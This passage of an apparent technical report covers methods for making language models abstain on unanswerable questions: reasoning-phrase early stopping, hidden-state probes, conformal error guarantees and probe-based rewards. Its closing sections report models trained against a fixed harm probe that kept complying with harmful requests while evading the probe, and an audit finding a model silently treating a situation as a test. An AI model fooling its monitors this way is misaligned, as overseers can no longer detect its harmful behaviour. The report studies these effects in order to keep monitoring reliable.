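A monitor can look for doubt in a reasoning model's text instead of its hidden state. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning about solvable and unanswerable school maths problems to find phrases that mark missing information. It collected 102 phrases, such as "impossible to determine", and proposed two rules that count them every 250 tokens.

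One rule stops the reasoning when the density of these phrases exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers ran each model on solvable problems and recorded the highest density that each piece of reasoning reached. They chose a value that only about 5% of solvable problems would exceed. If the threshold were 1 phrase per 100 tokens, reasoning with 4 phrases in its first 250 tokens would stop, because its density is 1.6 per 100 tokens.

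The other rule compares the number of phrases so far, *N*, with the number expected after *t* tokens. If the gaps between phrases in solvable problems have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the rule calculates

*z* = (*N* − *t*/μ) / √(*t*σ²/μ³)

For example, if μ and σ are both 500 tokens, we expect 4 phrases after 2,000 tokens. Finding 10 gives *z* = 6/2 = 3, an unusually high count.

Averaged over the models tested, the density rule stopped the reasoning on 49% to 75% of unanswerable problems in four maths datasets, but on only 3% to 6% of solvable ones. It saved 41% to 70% of the tokens on unanswerable problems. It did worst on UMWP, where the reasoning often ended before the first check.

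Xie and colleagues also tested the kind of probe that *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* uses to interrupt reasoning. They set its threshold on the same school maths problems as the density rule's. The table shows the share of problems on which each method stopped Qwen3-14B:

| Dataset | Unanswerable, probe | Unanswerable, phrases | Solvable, probe | Solvable, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
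| GSM-MC | 88% | 88% | 6% | 4% |
| UMWP | 68% | 69% | 3% | 7% |
| MiP | 94% | 83% | 40% | 6% |
| MMLU maths | 95% | 86% | 41% | 6% |

GSM-MC comes from the same source as the problems used to set the thresholds. On MiP and MMLU, the datasets least similar to those problems, the full probe stopped about 40% of the solvable problems. A probe restricted to a single direction cut this to 19% on MiP and 13% on MMLU while still stopping at least 95% of the unanswerable problems. On the other two datasets, it stopped 11% and 14% of the solvable problems, more than the full probe did.

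The phrases can only reveal doubts that a model writes down, and the method isn't suited to models that answer immediately. The operator also has to decide whether, after a stop, the system should abstain, ask the user a question or do something else.

### How the methods compare

Each method has different practical requirements, which may matter more to a developer than a few points of accuracy:

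| Method | Access needed | Labelled data | Running cost | Transfer | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to abstain | Text only | None | A few tokens | Depends on model and wording | Beat a probe gate in four models (Kamiński and colleagues) |
| Stated confidence | Text only | Some, to set a threshold | One extra question | Poor on false premises | AUROC of 0.88 on SelfAware in one model (Wagner) |
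| Semantic entropy | Text only | Some, to set a threshold | Several full answers | Poor on shared misconceptions | Nearly matched a probe on factual questions (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Training to abstain | Model weights | From one chosen problem to thousands of labelled ones | None | From one maths problem to history and science | 86% abstention with about 3% over-abstention (Li and Gu) |
| Probe or direction | Hidden states | Hundreds or thousands of questions | Very low | Ranking transfers better than the threshold | Beat asking the model on three of four passage datasets (Luo and colleagues) |
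| Phrases in the reasoning | Reasoning text | Solvable problems, plus paired problems to find the phrases | Saves tokens | Good across maths datasets | Far fewer false stops than a probe on new maths datasets (Xie and colleagues) |

A developer can also combine methods, for instance by training a model to abstain and then adding a gate. But the gate can only lower the model's coverage, because it cannot supply an answer when the model has abstained.

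### Differences between domains

For questions about passages, the value of a hidden-state method depends on how well the model can already judge the passage. Luo and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B whether each passage contained enough information. They compared its replies with directions from other datasets, and with classifiers made by fine-tuning the model on other datasets. The table averages the published accuracies for each test set:

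| Test set | Asking the model | Direction from another dataset | Classifier from another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 85.6% | 84.6% | 73.3% |
| RepLiQA | 87.0% | 90.4% | 73.9% |
| MuSiQue, curated | 58.9% | 76.2% | 71.0% |
| MuSiQue, full | 53.5% | 69.3% | 57.5% |

The direction helped most on MuSiQue's multi-step questions, where asking the model worked poorly. But its threshold flagged about half of each test set, matching the true share of unanswerable questions. The other two methods had no such adjustment, so the comparison favours the direction. This match also means that the direction wrongly flagged about as many answerable questions as it missed unanswerable ones. It therefore flagged about 15% of the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 and 31% in the full MuSiQue, which is too high for many uses.

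In maths, studies disagree about whether instructions increase abstention. Li and Gu found that an instruction raised Qwen3-4B's abstention from 47% to 75% on a test set that included problems from the MiP collection. Xie and colleagues tried two other prompts on MiP problems, and the models they tested abstained about 1% of the time with or without them. One of those prompts told the model to answer only if confident, without mentioning missing information. Wording can't fully explain the disagreement, because the two studies' abstention rates already differed without any instruction. The choice of models and the way each study identified abstentions probably matter too.

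For open factual questions, sampling, probes and training all help, but they usually lose some correct answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward based on checking its replies against retrieved documents. On PopQA, the model then abstained on 55.2% of questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. It therefore answered about 18% of all questions correctly, compared with up to 22% before.

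Abstention rates don't measure whether a model corrects a false premise, which a good reply also has to do. When Wagner told models to point out false assumptions in CREPE's questions, an automatic check confirmed that Llama 3.1 8B correctly objected to 47% of the false premises and Qwen2.5-7B to 61%. Some of the objections the check didn't confirm were new errors, but others were valid.

There are fewer comparisons for code. Kamiński and colleagues used Python tasks only in their dialogues, and Du and Hu's experiments on impossible code tested detection and steering but did not compare a gate with an instruction. The comparisons so far also don't show whether a gate would outperform an instruction on medical questions with missing details, such as MediQ's, or on questions about images.

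## What would it take to guarantee a given error rate?

An operator can cap a model's error rate by making it abstain whenever its confidence score falls below a threshold. Choosing the threshold requires labelled questions similar to those users will ask, often hundreds of them, and a strict cap may force the model to decline most questions. A score that predicts errors more accurately reduces the number it has to decline, and a hidden-state signal could help provide one.

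### A score, a threshold and a trade-off

Researchers have studied this approach, called selective prediction, since about the 1950s. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied it to modern image classifiers. The system gives each of the classifier's answers a confidence score and withholds any answer that scores below a threshold. Researchers judge the result by its coverage, the share of questions answered, and its selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. In the invented set of 100 questions from the start, coverage was 66% and selective risk was 32%.

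A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the score distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, also lowers risk. The risk-coverage curve, which *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) credits to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), plots risk against coverage. An operator can fix the coverage and minimize the risk or, to guarantee an error rate, fix the risk and maximize the coverage.

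It isn't enough to pick a threshold that gives few errors on a labelled sample, because the sample may have been lucky. Suppose *m* answers in the sample pass the threshold and *k* of them are wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv solve for the true error rate *b* at which so few errors would have only a small probability δ:

Σ C(*m*, *j*) *b*ʲ (1 − *b*)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over *j* = 0 to *k*

With no errors, this becomes (1 − *b*)ᵐ = δ. Certifying an error rate of 1% with 95% confidence therefore takes about 300 answers if none are wrong, or 473 if one is. The algorithm loosens the threshold when *b* is below the target and tightens it otherwise. It divides δ among the thresholds it tries, since each additional threshold is another chance for one to pass by luck.

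They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, with a network that got about 6.5% of all pictures wrong. Each target came with 99.9% confidence:

| Target error rate | Error rate on new pictures | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 79% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 85% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 96% |

How much coverage must be given up to reach a given error rate depends on how well the score ranks the answers. On ImageNet, a harder collection, the error rate at 60% coverage was 10% when answers were ranked by the network's highest class probability, but more than 20% when they were ranked by a score based on repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off.

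### The same detector at two base rates

Suppose a detector catches 90% of unanswerable questions and wrongly flags 10% of answerable ones. The table shows what happens with 10,000 questions:

| | 5% unanswerable | 50% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions flagged | 450 of 500 | 4,500 of 5,000 |
| Answerable questions flagged | 950 of 9,500 | 500 of 5,000 |
| All flags | 1,400 | 5,000 |
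| Share of flags that are correct | 32% | 90% |
| Share of unflagged questions that are unanswerable | 0.6% | 10% |

When only 5% of questions are unanswerable, two out of three flags are mistakes. For 90% of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only 50 of the 9,500 answerable questions, or about 0.5%. Most published methods fall far short of that. Even the version of Qwen3-4B that Li and Gu trained on the payphone problem, with 86% abstention and 3.2% over-abstention, would be right in only about 59% of its abstentions.

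The last row shows the opposite trend. An operator who cares only about avoiding answers to unanswerable questions would prefer the detector's results at the 5% rate, where it cuts the share of unanswerable questions among those let through from 5% to 0.6%.

About half the questions in most of the benchmarks are unanswerable, so an operator has to estimate the proportion of unanswerable questions from its own users before it can interpret a benchmark result.

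### Conformal abstention

Conformal methods turn a set of labelled examples into a threshold with a stated error bound. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied one to Google's Gemini Pro:

1. Collect *n* questions with known answers, called the calibration set, and choose a maximum error rate α.
2. Let the model answer each question, and give each answer a confidence score. Their simplest score was the number of ten additional sampled answers that agreed with the main one.
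3. For each possible threshold, count the wrong answers *W* that would get through.
4. Use the lowest threshold that satisfies

   (*W* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

For example, with 99 calibration questions and α = 5%, at most 4 wrong answers may reach the score threshold, since (4 + 1)/100 = 5%. If 7 wrong answers score at least 7 but only 4 score at least 8, the system answers when at least 8 of the 10 samples agree.

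The extra 1 in the formula counts the next user's question as an error in advance, to allow for the worst case. If that question comes from the same source as the 99 calibration questions, each of the 100 is equally likely to be the one the user asks. The formula also sets a minimum size for the calibration set. With fewer than 19 questions, 1/(*n* + 1) exceeds 5%, so the system would have to abstain on every question even if it had answered none of the calibration questions wrongly.

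This argument holds for any score, even a random one, though with a random score the system would have to decline many more questions. *Pause and Reflect* (2026), which applies the method to reasoning models, notes that always abstaining satisfies the bound trivially. A hidden-state probe therefore can't supply the guarantee, but it could reduce the number of questions the system has to decline to meet it.

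### What the bound promises

The bound applies to the error rate averaged over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, and *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) points out that the rate after any particular draw can be higher. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give versions that hold with high probability. Under their simplest formula, a 5% average bound from 1,000 calibration questions becomes about 8.8% with 95% confidence, although tighter formulas exist.

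The bound also limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. This differs from selective risk, as their results on Temporal Sequences show. In this dataset, each question describes someone's day and asks when they could have gone somewhere. The target was 10%, and the largest calibration set had 3,200 questions. Dividing the average error rate by the average coverage gives the last column:

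| Confidence score | Wrong, of all questions | Abstained | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | 6.5% | 11.2% | 7.3% |
| Probability of the answer | 8.4% | 21.9% | 10.8% |

Both scores met the target, but more than 10% of the answers given by the system using the second score were wrong. That system also declined twice as many questions, probably because a long answer's probability is a poor guide to whether it is right. On TriviaQA's short answers, the two scores did about equally well.

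### Using signals from inside the model

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, aim for a bound on the answers that users actually see. Apart from a small correction for sample size, it rests on this relationship:

share of answers that are right = accuracy × share of right answers kept / coverage

If a model gets 40% of questions right, and a gate lets it answer half of the questions while keeping 75% of the right answers, then 0.40 × 0.75/0.50 = 60% of the answers it gives are right. Whatever score the gate uses, this model can answer at most 0.40/0.95, or 42%, of the questions if 95% of its answers are to be right.

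The score comes from the hidden states at each token of the reply. It measures how much the MLP blocks, which seem to store many of a model's facts, contribute to the state and how far they change its direction. It also takes into account whether the state resembles those of earlier correct answers. In Gemma 3 4B, the score separated correct from incorrect answers with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.86 on six datasets, ahead of every alternative in the main comparison. However, it was trained on labelled answers, and most of the alternatives were not.

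On average, 75% of the answers given were correct, which was the best result in the study but far below what most people would want from a guarantee. The proof also treats accuracy on the calibration set as the model's true accuracy. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 40%, the measured accuracy will commonly be off by about five points, so the bound is less reliable than it appears when the calibration set is small.

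Neither study was designed to test unanswerable questions. Their theory could cover such questions if the calibration set included them and any attempt to answer one counted as an error. The set would then need the same kinds of unanswerable questions that users ask, in roughly the same proportion.

### When users' questions change

The guarantee depends on future questions resembling the calibration set, and a change in the share of unanswerable questions alone can break it. Suppose the detector with the 90% and 10% rates is used on 10,000 questions, and only answers to unanswerable questions count as errors. If 5% of the questions are unanswerable, 50 of those 500 get answered, an error rate of 0.5% over all questions. If 20% are unanswerable, the same detector and threshold let through 200 errors, or 2%.

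*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* shows how to extend a bound to a changed population by adding a measure of how much that population differs from the original. In this example, the difference is 15 percentage points, so a bound of 0.5% becomes 15.5%. The new bound is correct but nearly useless, since the actual rate is 2%.

New kinds of question can weaken a guarantee more than a new mix can, because the scores shift. The threshold that flagged nearly every maths problem and no SQuAD question is an extreme case. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested guarantees on structured outputs, such as JSON data, after a change of dataset. Across 16 such changes, a fixed conformal threshold and a method that adjusts the threshold as feedback arrives each missed the target 14 times.

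A stricter monitor, which withheld output whenever it couldn't certify the error rate, had no violations and still released 65% to 97% of outputs where the target was achievable. But it needed feedback on whether each output was right, including those it withheld. The paper proves that if feedback comes only from released outputs and the data can change in any way, no method can keep such a guarantee and still release anything.

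For a chatbot, this would mean regularly checking whether questions it had declined really lacked an answer. Ordinary use gives no such feedback, because someone who reads "I don't know" usually can't tell the operator whether an answer existed.

### Errors in the grading

A guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the labels. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked three automatic graders by hand on 100 answers from Temporal Sequences. The two that compared words made 45 and 13 mistakes, while Gemini Pro, which was asked to compare meanings, made 4. They chose Gemini Pro and calculated that the true error rate could be up to five percentage points above the measured one, so a measured rate of 5% could mean a true rate of 10%.

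Unanswerable questions also cause disputes that better grading can't settle. Some questions labeled unanswerable in SQuAD 2.0 have answers, and people disagree about whether "Did we invent math or discover it?" has one. A reply that corrects a false premise may count as an abstention, an answer or an error, depending on the grading rules. If 7% of the labels in a calibration set are wrong, the true error rate could be well above a promised 1%.

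### Access to the largest models

A probe reads a model's hidden states, which are available only to whoever runs the model. A company that uses a model through a paid interface can't use a probe, but it can compute a score from sampled answers and sometimes from token probabilities. *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) describes the same obstacle in research on whether models can report their own internal states. The models most likely to have this ability belong to the leading companies, and outsiders can't examine them directly.

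*Grounding Probes* (2026) offers a partial workaround. A small open model (Qwen2.5, up to 14 billion parameters) reads another model's reply, and a probe on the small model's hidden states classifies whether the reply is a hallucination. This may work well when the evidence is in a passage supplied to both models. The probe can't measure the first model's knowledge, and it runs only after the answer is written, although the operator could still withhold that answer.

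The evidence on unanswerable questions comes mostly from open models with fewer than 35 billion parameters, although a few studies went up to 70 billion. Size alone isn't a technical barrier to studying larger models. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested lie detectors, including probes, on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When prompts induced the models to lie, detection improved with model capability. This is mildly encouraging, but lying differs from lacking an answer, and the probes did much worse on models trained to lie.

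Laboratories use internal signals in their own models for other purposes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect misuse. Existing designs failed under changes that matter in production, especially the move from short inputs to long ones, so the team developed new ones. Such changes also break a conformal guarantee, and they would probably affect a probe for missing information in long documents.

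In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) translated hidden states into ordinary text while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. Anthropic's explanation of how Claude 3.5 Haiku declines questions about unfamiliar names is still the AI lab work closest to this report's subject, but it describes a mechanism and gives no error rate for a gate that decides when to abstain.

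### Training on a probe's score

Developers could also train the model to make fewer errors by using a probe's score as a reward. But the model could learn to get better scores without making fewer errors, and the probe would then no longer work as a gate.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to train Gemma 3 12B to deal with invented facts in its long replies. One pair of probes found factual claims and flagged the doubtful ones. The model then chose whether to maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim, and another pair scored its retractions and corrections. These scores were part of the reward for reinforcement learning.

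The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Most of this reduction came from inserting the retractions and corrections into the text, which fixed some claims and seemed to reduce hallucinations in the text that followed. Without probes running alongside it, the trained model improved by only 10%. It made about as many factual claims per reply as before (63.4, compared with 63.6), so the improvement didn't come from vaguer replies. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, against an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini 2.5 Pro check the claims with web search. But Gemini supplied the probes' training labels and graded the final results.

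The reward probes selected good corrections about as well using the trained model's hidden states as using the original model's. Separate probes, which played no part in the reward, flagged doubtful claims. In the finished system, 85% of their flags were correct, but they caught only 56% of the hallucinations.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a September 2026 study from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, got a much worse result from fixed probes. It trained models to lower the score of a probe for harmful content. When the probe stayed fixed, the training loss fell to zero, but the models kept complying with harmful requests. Training had moved their hidden states across the probe's boundary without changing their behaviour.

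The two results are compatible because the fixed probes read different things. Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the new model's text, so the new model could raise its reward only by writing different text. In the other study, the probe read the hidden states of the model being trained, so that model could raise its reward by changing those states. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which uses a probe to reward a generator of training problems, uses a frozen copy for the same reason. It also reports that an accurate, well-calibrated probe can be a poor reward if it gives nearly the same score to everything the model currently writes.

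Refitting the probe after each update also worked. In the ETH Zurich study, this raised Qwen3-14B's score on a test of honesty under pressure from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the kind of probe, with no loss of general ability. New probes fitted after training separated honest from dishonest text with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. For harmful content, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 after training and 0.88 to 0.89 before. Wehner and Fritz (2025) also recovered high accuracy by retraining their probes in an earlier experiment on toxic language, reported in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*.

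These figures come from balanced test sets, with 250 examples of each kind in the ETH Zurich study, so they don't show how many flags would be correct in ordinary use. The probes also targeted hallucination, dishonesty, harm and toxicity. The closest work on abstention, *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026), uses a model's internal beliefs to choose fine-tuning examples, aiming to reduce both invented answers and needless abstentions. It doesn't use a probe's score as a reward.

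An error-rate guarantee doesn't carry over when the model is trained further, even if the probe's AUROC stays high. The calibration scores came from the old model, and the new one may give the same questions different scores and answers. The operator would have to refit the probe, run the calibration questions again and set a new threshold after every update.
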